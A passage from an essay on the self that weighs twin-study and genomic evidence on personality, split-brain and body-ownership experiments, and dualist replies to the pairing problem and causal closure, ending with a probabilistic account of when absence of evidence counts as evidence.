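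Goutos also proposes that the brainstem and cerebellum keep a person's point of view stable by coordinating the timing of signals. If so, disrupting them should disturb people's sense of where they are and which actions are their own, even if they can still see and hear normally. But some people born without a cerebellum are awake and responsive. Goutos replies that being responsive doesn't prove someone has a normal point of view, but researchers could test such people's sense of ownership and location directly. If they found nothing unusual, Goutos would be wrong about the cerebellum, but a subject could still be a continuous physical process.

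## What does the evidence show about how a self is formed?

Identical twins start life with the same genes, while fraternal twins share only about half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twins grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra likeness probably comes from their genes.

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, combined nearly every study of this kind published between 1958 and 2012. They found 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits, from height to religious belief. For personality, the scores of identical twins had a correlation of 0.47 and those of fraternal twins 0.23. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's score perfectly predicted the other's, and 0 that it was no help at all.) Researchers can turn these two numbers into rough estimates of why people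 differ:

- Genes: 2 × (0.47 − 0.23) = 0.48
- Shared upbringing: (2 × 0.23) − 0.47 = −0.01
- Everything else: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53

The first line doubles the difference because identical twins share twice as much of the DNA that varies as fraternal twins do. The second line comes to effectively zero, so growing up in the same home doesn't seem to make people more alike in personality. "Everything else" includes friends and illnesses the twins don't share, chance, and mistakes in filling out questionnaires.

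These estimates assume that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that shape their personalities. They also come mostly from rich countries. About a third of the studies studied American twins, and almost none studied African or South American twins.

### What "48% heritable" means

The estimate for genes is called heritability. A heritability of 48% means that, in the populations studied, genetic differences account for about 48% of the variation between people. It doesn't mean that genes made 48% of Anna's character. The number of arms a person has depends heavily on genes, but its heritability is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are the result of accidents.

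The biologist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why nobody can divide up one person's character in this way. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, agree that genes and environments interact, but argue that we can still compare what different causes do. They are right, since we can ask what would have happened to the wall with weaker mortar.

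Even divorce is heritable, but Turkheimer (2024) warns in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* that the word "heritable" wrongly suggests such behavior is programmed into our genes. Genes might make some people a little more quarrelsome, but the same genes would lead to no divorces in a country where divorce isn't allowed.

### 1,260 variants

Researchers first tried to link personality to a handful of genes, such as one that affects the brain chemical serotonin. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report that almost none of those early findings held up. Geneticists then searched the whole genome for common variants, places where many people's DNA differs by a single letter. In 2010, one such search, of 4,000 Italians, found nothing. Samples of that size were far too small because each variant has a tiny effect.

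In September 2026, Schwaba and a large consortium published a much bigger search for genetic variants linked to personality. It combined 46 groups, with up to 1.14 million people who had given DNA and answered questions about their personalities. According to Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), the team linked 1,260 variants to five broad traits, including extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). Together, common variants account for 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation in each trait.

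A correlation between DNA and personality could still be misleading, because people in one region may share both certain genetic variants and a local culture. Comparing siblings avoids this problem because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA each child inherits, as in a randomized experiment. Schwaba and colleagues found that genetic differences between siblings predict differences in their personalities just as strongly as among unrelated people. This is good evidence that the variants are causes of personality differences.

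Genes may be very indirect causes of character. DeJong (2026), in *New study finds the DNA of personality is linked to life outcomes*, describes one possible route. People with variants linked to openness to experience tended to move to more cosmopolitan neighborhoods, and living there may have made them more open still. Matthews and Turkheimer, in *Three Legs of the Missing Heritability Problem*, call the lack of such step-by-step accounts the "mechanism gap". Naturalists who ask their critics for a causal account should admit that their own has this gap, since they know that genes affect character but mostly don't know how.

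### Does the missing heritability come from past lives?

Twin studies put the heritability of personality at nearly 50%, but common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in personality. Geneticists call the difference missing heritability, and it occurs for many other traits.

Christopher (2017), in *Science's Big Problem, Reincarnation's Big Potential, and Buddhists' Profound Embarrassment*, argues that researchers haven't found the genetic basis of many inborn traits because much of what is inborn doesn't come from DNA. Christopher quotes the geneticist David Goldstein, who in 2008 called the meager results of the early searches "absolutely beyond belief". On Christopher's view, many inborn tendencies carry over from previous lives. Children could still resemble their parents on this view, because an aggressive soul, for example, might be drawn to aggressive parents.

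Geneticists have more ordinary explanations. Common variants are only part of the genome, so Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, including rare variants. Averaged over 34 traits, DNA accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from how closely relatives in the same database resembled each other.

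Neuroticism was one of those traits, so the table compares the main estimates for personality. It includes an earlier meta-analysis, *Heritability of personality*, which found that the estimate depended on the kind of relatives researchers compared.

| Method | Trait | Variation due to genes |
|---|---|---|
| Twins (Polderman and colleagues) | Personality | 48% |
| Twins (*Heritability of personality*) | Personality | 47% |
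| Other families and adoptions (*Heritability of personality*) | Personality | 22% |
| Relatives in Britain (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Neuroticism | 21% |
| Whole genomes (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Neuroticism | 19% |
| Common variants (Schwaba's consortium) | Five traits | 7–11% |

These studies used different people and questionnaires, so small differences between the rows mean little. But DNA already accounts for most of the similarity between ordinary relatives. The main open question is why the figure from twins is twice as high.

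The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks the twin studies are wrong. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, he points out that three DNA-based methods, each used on different people, all give an average heritability of about 30% across many traits. Twin studies of the same traits give 50% to 60%, probably because they count some effects of the environment as genetic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* considers the dispute unresolved. Twin studies also give higher figures for traits such as white blood cell count, and it is hard to see how social influences could have inflated those.

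There are several likely reasons why twin studies give higher estimates of personality's heritability than other methods do. Nivard suggests in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* that twins may rate themselves as alike for non-genetic reasons. Identical twins also share every combination of genes, while other relatives share few of them, so effects that depend on combinations would show up mostly in identical twins. Large genetic studies often measure personality with a few quick questions, which lowers their estimates.

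These findings don't disprove reincarnation, but Christopher's argument depended on genetic research continuing to fail, and that research has since had some success. The idea that souls choose similar parents also can't explain the sibling results, because two sisters have the same parents, yet the one with more variants linked to extraversion tends to be more outgoing. To account for this, souls would have to choose embryos by their DNA, and Christopher puts the chance of finding a good match at zero.

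The evidence better supports Christopher's point that identical twins can be very different. In one large study of twins, identical pairs died more than ten years apart on average. If neither genes nor a shared home explains such differences, what does?

### Forty mice and some lopsided flies

In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which 40 genetically identical mice lived together for three months. Their enclosure had several levels joined by tubes, and electronic tags recorded where each mouse went. The mice became less and less alike. Some explored nearly everywhere, while others kept to a few favorite places. The mice that ranged more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation.

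We can't tell from the experiment whether exploring produced the neurons or the neurons led to more exploring. But it shows that individuals can become different even with the same genes and in what looks like the same environment. Perhaps one mouse happened to lose an early fight and became more cautious, which gave it fewer chances to become bold.

Gerit Linneweber and colleagues went further in 2020, also in *Science*, by finding a physical cause. They put fruit flies one at a time on a platform between two dark stripes that the flies could see but not reach. Some flies walked back and forth between the stripes in nearly straight lines, and others wandered. Each fly kept its style when the researchers retested it. The style didn't run in families, and inbreeding the flies until they were almost genetically identical didn't make them behave more alike.

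The difference came from a group of neurons in the visual system. As a fly develops, these cells send out branches partly at random, so the wiring on the left never quite matches the right. The more lopsided a fly's wiring was, the straighter it walked. This link disappeared when the researchers silenced the cells, and flies headed for the stripes more directly when the researchers made their wiring more lopsided.

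Christopher suggests that the personalities of animals might also carry over from earlier lives. But no earlier life is needed to explain a fly's preference for walking straight. Nobody can do the fly experiment on people, and this preference is much simpler than a sense of humor. Still, a human brain has vastly more connections than a fly's, and it would be surprising if they all formed exactly as planned.

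Naturalists who say that genes and local conditions fix which selves come to exist must therefore count among those conditions events as small as which way a nerve fiber happened to grow. If they count only things that parents and doctors could list, such as diet, home and school, the claim is false about character.

### How many subjects does a split brain have?

Surgeons may also have changed how many subjects of experience there are in one person. The patients in Zuboff's spoon example had severe epilepsy, and to treat it, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers between the two halves of the brain. The right half sees what is on the left and controls the left hand, but usually only the left half can speak. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who tested such patients in the 1960s with his student Michael Gazzaniga, concluded that each half had a mind of its own.

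Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017 with two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could indicate whether and where something appeared anywhere in view, equally well by speaking or by using either hand. Yet they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched a shape on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception but left one conscious person.

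Gazzaniga and others replied that the two halves of the brain might be exchanging cues. If the right half sees something and moves the eyes toward it, the left half can detect the movement and report that something is there. This would explain why the patients did well at noticing or locating a shape but badly at comparing details. Smooth coordination doesn't prove that there is one subject either, since two people can also coordinate their movements.

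The effects of the operation also depend on exactly what the surgeons cut. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues scanned patients who had had it. Where surgeons had cut the whole band, activity in the two halves had largely stopped rising and falling together. In one patient who had kept about a centimeter of fibers at the back, activity in the two halves was coordinated nearly normally. So a small remnant can preserve most of the coordination, and older reports without a precise record of what remained are hard to interpret.

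Some philosophers think a split-brain patient is two subjects, some think one, and some think there is no exact number. The experiments haven't settled this, because they measure what patients can do and report, and the results are consistent with all three views. The blogger exapologist treats the disunity of the self as evidence for naturalism over theism, arguing that people need a deeply unified self to be morally accountable or immortal. This conclusion is premature because researchers still disagree about whether even split-brain patients are divided.

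### Joined at the head

Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters joined at the head, died in 2003 during an operation to separate them. Each had a complete brain. Christopher quotes one of them as saying, "We are two completely separate individuals who are stuck to each other." They had the same genes and had spent 29 years in the same places, but they wanted different careers.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are a harder case. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Their family says each can see some of what the other sees and taste some of what she eats. When Krista ate ketchup as a small child, Tatiana, who hated it, reportedly tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Most of this evidence comes from relatives, journalists and informal demonstrations, and researchers have published few controlled tests.

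If the reports are accurate, the sisters share a good deal of sensation but remain two people, each with her own likes and dislikes and each able to say "I". It isn't clear whether they share one experience of tasting ketchup or have two experiences with the same cause. Either way, the twins and the split-brain patients suggest that the number of subjects of experience depends on how much brains are connected and where. In some cases, there may be no whole number for further research to find.

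### Whose hand is this?

People can easily be misled about which body parts are their own. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid volunteers' left arms behind a screen and put a rubber hand in view. They stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with paintbrushes at the same time. Many volunteers began to feel the touch where they saw it, and some said the rubber hand felt like their own. When they closed their eyes and pointed to their left hand, they pointed too far toward the rubber one.

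In 2008, Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson tested whether people could experience another person's whole body as their own. Volunteers wore a headset showing the view from another person's head, then shook hands with that person, so they saw their own body opposite them. Many felt that the other body was theirs. A knife moved near that body made them sweat more than a knife moved near their own.

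Expectation may explain part of these results. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues tested more than 300 people and found that those who respond most to hypnotic suggestion also report the strongest rubber-hand illusions. Ehrsson and others dispute how much this matters, since the illusion weakens when the brushstrokes are out of sync. But nobody in these experiments wondered who was having the strange feeling. The illusions change which body seems to be mine without explaining why any point of view is mine.

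A stroke or brain tumor can change what people recognize as their own body and what they desire. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients insist that their own left arm belongs to someone else. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had developed a sexual interest in children that he couldn't control. He had a tumor pressing on the front of his brain. The urges went away when surgeons removed the tumor but returned within a year, and a scan showed that it had grown back.

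A person's memory and character can also change independently. In the 1990s Stanley Klein and colleagues studied a student known as W.J., who hit her head and forgot her time at college and a period before it. She could still describe her personality accurately, including how it had changed at college. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. The relatives were most likely to feel that a patient was no longer the same person when the patient's moral character had changed, and memory loss mattered much less.

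### Does the brain produce the self or transmit it?

In an 1897 lecture, the philosopher and psychologist William James accepted that thought depends on the brain but denied that this rules out life after death. He suggested that the brain might transmit thought, as colored glass transmits and tints light, rather than produce it, as a kettle produces steam. Brain damage would then change a person's mental life without affecting its source, just as a scratch on the glass changes the light passing through without affecting where it comes from.

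James was right that a correlation between brains and minds fits both ideas. Every injury in the previous section also fits both, if we assume that a damaged brain distorts what comes through.

A few people with very little visible brain tissue have functioned well enough to show that brains can adapt to a remarkable degree, but these cases don't show that people can do without brains. Some people think they favor transmission. Christopher cites the neurologist John Lorber, who described a mathematics student at Sheffield with an IQ of 126 and "virtually no brain". Fluid had filled most of the space inside the student's skull. But fluid that builds up slowly can squeeze brain tissue against the skull without destroying all of it, and Lorber's scans couldn't show how many neurons were left. In 2007 French doctors described a man with the same condition who worked as a civil servant and had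 a family, but whose IQ was 75.

The teacher's tumor changed what he wanted, and brain disease can make a kind person cruel. These changes are hard to explain if the brain only transmits the mind, because a broken radio may crackle but doesn't turn a gardening program into a political speech. A defender of transmission can say that the brain contributes these traits, as the glass contributes the color. But then character, memory and the feeling of owning a body all come from the brain. The source supplies only a bare subject with nothing to distinguish it from any other, and the survival of that subject would hardly comfort a grieving spouse.

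More ambitious versions are testable. If the brain only transmits memories, someone might recover a memory after losing all the tissue that could have stored it. Some people with severe dementia reportedly start talking clearly and suddenly shortly before they die, but doctors rarely know which tissue those patients had lost permanently and which had only stopped working.

Another test is whether people can learn things while their brains aren't working. Sam Parnia and colleagues put pictures on high shelves in hospitals, where they could be seen only from near the ceiling. In 2014 they reported on 2,060 cardiac arrests. None of the 140 survivors they interviewed described a picture, though most of the arrests had happened in rooms without a shelf. In a second study, published in 2023, none of the 28 survivors interviewed identified the picture either. Because there were so few chances of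 success, these results count only slightly against transmission, but a single clear success under good controls would have been very hard for the production view to explain.

Changing a brain changes what people can do, what they are like and which body feels like theirs, and it may even change how many subjects there are. But these experiments cannot test for a bare subject that is distinct from its abilities, character and body, nor do they explain why there is any experience to change. A defender of transmission can still propose that such a subject explains why experience exists, but has to give up the claim that it remembers, loves or chooses anything without a brain.

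## If selves are not physical, what ties each one to a body?

A woman in a café decides to pick up her tea. Her hand moves, and the hand of the man at the next table doesn't. If she is an organism, this is easy to explain, because nerves run from her brain to her arm and not to his. If she is a soul, something else has to explain why she can move her hand and not his.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, building on an idea of John Foster's, developed this question into the pairing problem. Suppose two guns go off at the same moment and two people die. We can say which gun killed which person because each bullet traveled through space from one gun to one victim.

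Speaks (2006), in *Arguments against dualism*, applies the same question to minds. Suppose Anna and Ben decide at the same moment to raise a hand, and both hands go up. Anna's decision raised her own hand. But if souls are outside space, Anna's soul is no closer to her hand than Ben's soul is, and no path leads from either soul to either hand.

Perhaps Anna's soul fits Anna's brain because of what it is like, as a key fits a lock. Kim's answer relies on the possibility of perfect duplicates, like the twins on distant planets in Himma's argument for souls. If the twins' souls and brains are exactly alike, each soul fits both brains equally well. Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

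1. If two things differ in what they can affect, this is at least partly because they differ in what they are like or in how they are related to the things they affect.
2. If souls control brains, two souls that are exactly alike could control different brains that are exactly alike.
3. Souls have no relation to brains that could explain this difference.
4. So souls don't control brains.

In the 1640s Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul outside space could move a body. Kim's problem is more general, because it also arises between two souls. If one soul could affect another directly, something would have to explain why it affected that soul and not a third.

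### A basic fact, or a place

Dualists can reject step 1. Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn, among others, doubt that anything has to pair a cause with its effect. Perhaps it is just a basic fact that Anna's soul moves Anna's hand. Physical explanations also end somewhere. The bullet's path matches a gun to a victim only because bullets obey laws of motion, and physicists eventually reach laws they can't explain by other laws.

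This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks unexplained pairings are impossible. But Shiller points out that such pairings can still make a theory less plausible, especially when it needs billions of them. If nothing explains why Anna's soul controls her brain today, nothing explains why it doesn't control Ben's tomorrow. A dualist would do better to propose a single law, for example that every sufficiently developed brain comes with one soul, which can affect only that brain.

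Dualists can also reject step 3 by saying that souls are in space. Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* observes that a soul located in its body meets Kim's condition. Kim replied with awkward questions, such as why a soul with a location wouldn't count as a material object. These questions don't rule out souls with locations. A soul could be in a particular place and still lack mass, charge and every other property that physics describes.

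### Which neurons?

Shiller thinks dualists can cope with Kim's problem but not with the same problem at the level of neurons. To pick up a cup of tea, a soul has to affect the correct neurons within the correct brain. Neurons that help control the hand don't differ systematically from those that help control the foot. They differ mostly in their connections to other neurons. The neurons involved in a single action are also scattered among billions of others, and the soul has to affect a different group for the next action.

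Each way of pairing a soul with a brain now becomes more complicated:

- **Location.** If a soul affects only the neurons it overlaps, it has to take on a very intricate shape and change it from moment to moment. The shape would then do the work, and it would be hard to see why deciding to raise a hand should produce the shape for raising a hand.
- **Union.** Descartes said that each soul is united with its body. A soul would need many such unions with different groups of neurons, and something would have to set them up as the brain grew.
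- **Matching properties.** A brain might create a soul that fits it, but the soul would also have to fit many thousands of groups of neurons in different ways.
- **Basic facts.** If nothing explains why a decision affects some neurons and not others, nothing explains why deciding to raise an arm doesn't make someone stamp a foot.

Alvin Plantinga suggested that God could ensure that each decision has the right effect. Shiller accepts that this would work for people who already believe in such a God, but it requires God to select the neurons for every decision, even one as minor as reaching for a cup.

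A physicalist has a simpler explanation. If a decision is activity in the brain, it affects the right neurons because it is connected to them. Those connections developed as the person learned to use her hands. Neuroscientists are far from knowing all the details, but they know what kind of thing to look for.

### Why does wine affect a soul?

Dualists also have to explain why a soul should change with its brain. Genes, injuries and drugs all affect what people are like, and even two glasses of wine can make a careful person reckless. A dualist can say that these traits come from the brain, as in James's comparison of the brain to colored glass, but then the soul accounts for less of what people are like.

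This reply also doesn't explain why a soul should ever lose consciousness. Koksvik (2006) is sympathetic to dualists, but acknowledges in *In Defence of Interactionism* that a hard blow to the head can make a person completely unconscious.

None of this is impossible if souls exist, because a law might make each soul depend on its brain in these ways.

### Souls that depend on brains

Some dualists start from this dependence. In William Hasker's emergent dualism, a brain produces a soul when it becomes complex enough. This explains why injuries and drugs affect the soul, and it clearly ties each soul to the brain that produces it. Hasker believes in souls partly because everything Anna sees at one moment appears to a single subject, whereas a brain is a system of many parts. But a system can do things that none of its parts can do alone, and having a unified experience might be one of them.

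In *Substance Dualism*, Lowe defends what he calls non-Cartesian dualism. He argues that a person is distinct from her body but has physical properties through it. Anna has a height because her body has one, and she moves at 60 miles an hour when her body is in a car going that fast. On this view she is where her body is, which solves Kim's original problem.

Lowe argues that a self is distinct from its body by imagining that surgeons replace Anna's body bit by bit. First they give her a bionic arm, and eventually they replace each nerve cell with an electronic circuit that does the same job. Lowe finds it very plausible that Anna would survive. Since no part of her biological body would survive, she can't be that body or any part of it.

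Someone who thinks that Anna is an organism will deny that she would survive. Even if she would, this doesn't show that she is anything more than physical things. A chess club can survive the replacement of all its members, and nobody concludes that it has a non-physical part. Lowe goes further and argues that persons have no parts at all, but his argument assumes that a person is not her body or any part of it, which the replacement story was supposed to show.

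Neither view solves the problem of the neurons. Even a soul that a brain produces must act on that brain, and if it does, some neurons will fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire.

### How good is the evidence for closure?

Causal closure, if true, rules this out. If physical causes are enough to raise Anna's hand, her decision can raise it only by being physical itself or by adding a second, unneeded cause.

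Papineau thinks the growth of science gave people evidence against dualism, though he begins *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) with a remark by the philosopher Stephen Clark that nobody could rationally suppose that antibiotics, electric lights or rockets to the moon disprove it. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a post on the Brains blog, he holds that support for closure built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century. By then physiologists had studied nerves and cells in detail and found ordinary physical causes but no sign of the special mental and vital forces that many earlier scientists had expected.

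This argument is inductive, so its strength depends on how much scientists have examined. They have explained how a nerve carries a signal and how a muscle contracts, but nobody has recorded everything that affects each neuron while a person makes a decision and then checked whether physical causes were enough. The history of physiology makes it unlikely that decisions are an exception, but it doesn't rule it out.

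Several contributors to Herzberg and von Wachter's journal issue *Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action* (2019) debate whether the evidence supports closure. Daniel von Wachter argues that physical causes never guarantee their effects. A rolling billiard ball will hit another ball unless something stops it, and the laws of motion don't rule that out. The laws describe which forces act in which situations, but to predict what will happen, physicists also have to assume that nothing else is acting. Von Wachter thinks experiments can't justify assuming that souls and God aren't acting.

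The philosopher of physics Michael Esfeld replies that the equations of modern theories include everything that determines how physical objects move, and that physicists can't simply add a clause allowing something outside to intervene.

Von Wachter is right that the equations alone don't prove that nothing else exists. But experiments can provide evidence about whether anything else is acting. If predictions that make no allowance for souls keep coming true in one kind of system after another, we have reason to expect the same in the next kind. That reason would be weak only if the next kind were very different, so a dualist has to explain why living brains are very different from the systems already tested.

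### Can anyone believe in closure?

In the same issue, Richard Swinburne argues that nobody could be justified in believing in closure. Scientists rely on one another's reports, and they trust a colleague's report because they think her intention to tell them what she saw caused her words. If they learned that a brain disorder was producing the words regardless of her intention, they would stop trusting them. But Swinburne says that if closure is true, intentions never cause words. So anyone who believes in closure because of scientific reports undermines their own evidence for it.

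Swinburne applies this to Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s. Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they chose and to note on a fast clock when they formed the intention. On average, electrical activity began to build up in their brains about 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active, but the time they gave for the intention was only about 200 milliseconds before. Some neuroscientists concluded that conscious intentions don't cause movements. Swinburne answers that the earlier brain activity might cause the intention, which then causes the movement. He also points out that the researchers relied on what people told them about their intentions.

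The point about Libet is good, but the argument against closure works only if intentions aren't physical. Swinburne defines a physical event as one that nobody has a special way of knowing about. Anna knows her own intention by having it, so it isn't physical by his definition. A physicalist will say that Anna's intention is a brain event that she can know about in a way others can't. If so, it can cause her words without violating closure. Swinburne's argument is much more damaging to someone who thinks intentions are non-physical and closure is true.

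### Which part of the equation changes?

The physicist Sean Carroll makes a more specific case for closure in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He argues that physicists already know the laws for the particles in a brain, even though nobody fully understands dark matter or the Big Bang. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak.

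Physicists have tested the Core Theory in particle collisions that transfer up to 10¹¹ electron volts, while chemical reactions in living things transfer less than 10² electron volts. The theory includes an equation for calculating the later states of the particles and fields in a brain from their present state. Anyone who thinks that minds affect behavior must either accept the equation's predictions or say how to change the equation.

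| What could change | How it might work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The fields | Minds act on particles through a new field. | Experiments would already have detected an ordinary field strong enough to matter in a brain. |
| The masses and charges of particles | An electron's mass or charge depends on what the mind is doing. | Energy and momentum wouldn't be conserved unless minds supplied or absorbed the difference. |
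| The states of particles | An electron can be "happy" or "sad" as well as having spin up or down. | Extra states would change how electrons scatter, and measurements rule this out. |
| The chances of quantum outcomes | Minds make some outcomes more likely than the usual rule allows. | A dualist has to supply an exact new rule. |

The last option probably leaves the most room for dualists. Quantum mechanics assigns a number, ψ, to each possible outcome of a measurement, and the outcome's probability is |ψ|², the square of the number's size. Carroll imagines replacing |ψ|² with a rule *f*(ψ, *M*), where *M* is something mental. Such a rule could alter the rate of chemical reactions in a brain without showing up in experiments on unconscious equipment. But to turn this into a theory, a dualist would have to say what *M* is, how it changes over time and how *f* combines it with ψ.

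Carroll's opponents object that physicists have tested the equation on a few particles at a time, not on brains. Page (2020) says in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll accepts that the data don't strictly rule out laws that apply only to very complex systems, but he replies that in the Core Theory, what happens to a field at one point depends only on the fields at that point, so an electron in a brain follows the same law as one in a rock. Particles in a brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If we divided a brain into cubes as wide as a standard length for electrons, there would be fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

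Page is right that this is an extrapolation, but it is well supported. It may seem harsh to demand an equation when physicalists can't write one for pain, but physicalists don't propose any change to physics. Anyone who does should at least be able to say where to look for it. Some physicists are willing to look. Kent (2026) writes in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that there is a significant chance that new laws of motion connected with consciousness remain to be found.

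Laws that tie nonphysical selves to bodies could be compatible with naturalism, as could the lawful mental forces that some nineteenth-century scientists believed in. Tegmark (2014) observes in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* that if souls pushed particles around, physicists could study the laws that souls obey, as they have studied new forces and particles before.

### Would a soul need energy?

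An older objection is that a soul that opened a channel in a neuron would add energy to the brain, violating conservation of energy. But the law is that energy stays constant in a closed system, one that nothing outside affects, and a brain affected by a soul isn't closed. Koksvik argues that well-supported versions of the law don't rule out souls that act on bodies. White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, argues that conservation laws don't support closure strongly enough to make denying it unscientific.

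*Causal closure principles and emergentism* mentions another reply, from the philosopher W. D. Hart. He proposed that minds have "psychic energy" that can turn into physical energy and back, so total energy would stay the same.

These replies show that conservation of energy doesn't refute dualism by itself, but they commit the dualist to a prediction. If souls add energy to brains, precise enough measurements would find more energy in a brain than physical sources supply. The difference might be too small to measure, because opening a few channels takes very little energy. Still, David Lewis had reason to call this kind of dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation" (quoted in Koksvik).

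### Minds that change nothing

To avoid all these difficulties, a dualist can say that experiences are non-physical and have no physical effects. This view is called epiphenomenalism, and Jackson held it when he devised the Mary thought experiment. Epiphenomenalists can accept closure and Carroll's equation, and they don't have to explain how a decision affects the right neurons.

Epiphenomenalism has a serious drawback. If pain has no effects, the painfulness of a burn doesn't make Anna pull her hand away or tell the doctor it hurts. Koksvik argues that her justification for believing she is in pain wouldn't depend on the pain either. Carroll adds that his zombie duplicate would write exactly the same article and insist just as sincerely that it was conscious. If introspection leads zombies to a false conclusion, he says, we shouldn't trust it as evidence that physics has left something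 out. Even if Anna is directly acquainted with her pain, an epiphenomenalist must accept that this acquaintance doesn't affect what she says about it.

William James also pointed out that things that damage the body mostly hurt, and things that keep it alive, such as eating, mostly feel good. Natural selection can explain this match if feelings affect what animals do, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have died out. If feelings have no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe, the match looks like luck. James's argument counts against epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't favor souls over physicalism, since most physicalists also think pain affects behavior.

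Esfeld suggests a way for minds to make a difference without violating any equation of physics. On a view that goes back to David Hume, laws of nature are just the best summary of everything that happens, and they don't force anything to happen. If non-physical minds freely move some matter, the summary will cover those movements too. If Anna had kept her hand still, the laws would have been slightly different. This makes free souls consistent with physics, but it doesn't explain why Anna's soul moves her hand and not someone else's.

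Simpson's *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024) also denies that a mental side of reality has to change the equations. On Simpson's view, the cosmos as a whole has mental properties that explain why it follows the laws it does. Carroll would object that if a mental property always accompanies the same physical state, we can predict behavior without mentioning it, so it might as well have no effect. But being able to leave something out of a prediction doesn't show that it has no effect. If every train from London to York stops in Doncaster, we can predict when trains will reach York without mentioning Doncaster, but they still go through it. Russellian monists can similarly say that experience is part of how physical causes work, though they can't point to any behavior that shows it.

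### Is it fair to ask for a causal account?

Physicists don't explain their basic laws, so it would be unfair to require dualists to explain every connection between souls and bodies. Physicalists also can't explain why the firing of C-fibers hurts. A dualist who holds that souls are conscious by nature doesn't have to derive consciousness from matter, but still hasn't explained why anything has such a nature.

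But we can fairly compare what each side leaves unexplained. Physicalists don't need to pair selves with bodies, because they don't treat them as separate things. They can also explain why a self changes when its brain does, and why a decision moves the correct hand. Dualists need extra laws for all of this, and those laws have to be at least as detailed as the wiring of a brain. This doesn't refute dualism, but it means that someone who rejects the naturalist's account of selves as incomplete can't offer souls as a more complete one.

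The demand doesn't affect every critic equally. Chalmers believes in non-physical experiences but not in souls, so he can say that each experience belongs to the brain that produces it. This avoids the pairing problem, but he must still either revise physics or accept that experience has no effects, unless he adopts Russellian monism.

List and others who believe in first-personal facts but not in nonphysical selves have even less to explain. The fact that I am this person is not a thing that could have gone to another body, so nothing has to tie it to this one. They also don't claim that such a fact moves particles. They therefore don't need a mechanism, just as we don't need a force to explain why today is Tuesday.

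Causal closure still poses some difficulty for first-personal facts. If it is true, physical causes were enough to make Nagel write that he found it puzzling to be Thomas Nagel, and he would have written the same words whether or not there was a first-personal fact behind them. Perry's account of how people use "I" helps explain why he put it that way. List can reply that his case for such facts never relied on their explaining anyone's behavior, but then the causal evidence does not support his case.

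## When does missing evidence count as evidence?

No instrument has detected a soul, and no theory has explained why a burn hurts. Critics of naturalism usually say that the missing soul proves little and the missing explanation proves a lot, while naturalists usually say the reverse. Scientists like the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", but anyone who relies on it has to apply it to both the soul and the explanation. Probability theory provides a better rule, which is that a failed search is stronger evidence of absence the more likely it was to succeed if there was something to find.

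### Looking for your keys

In *You look but do not find*, Brown and Key (2019) give the example of thinking your keys might be on the bookshelf. You look, see only books, and conclude that the keys aren't there.

Suppose you were 50% sure that the keys were on the shelf, and that you had an 80% chance of spotting them if they were. Before looking, you had a 40% chance of seeing the keys, which would have made you certain, and a 60% chance of seeing only books. Your belief after looking, averaged over both results, has to equal the 50% you started with. If the average were higher, you could expect to become more confident just by looking, so you should have been more confident already. Your belief after seeing only books, *x*, therefore has to satisfy this equation:

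0.5 = (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × *x*)

This makes *x* about 0.17. If you had only glanced from across the room and had a 10% chance of spotting the keys, *x* would be 0.47, so you would have learned almost nothing.

The general rule, for any hypothesis H and possible finding E, is:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given no E) × P(no E)

The probability of H before we look for E is a weighted average of its probability if we find E and its probability if we don't. So if finding E would raise the probability of H, not finding E must lower it, unless we already knew whether we would find E. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false taken literally, though missing evidence often counts for so little that we can ignore it.

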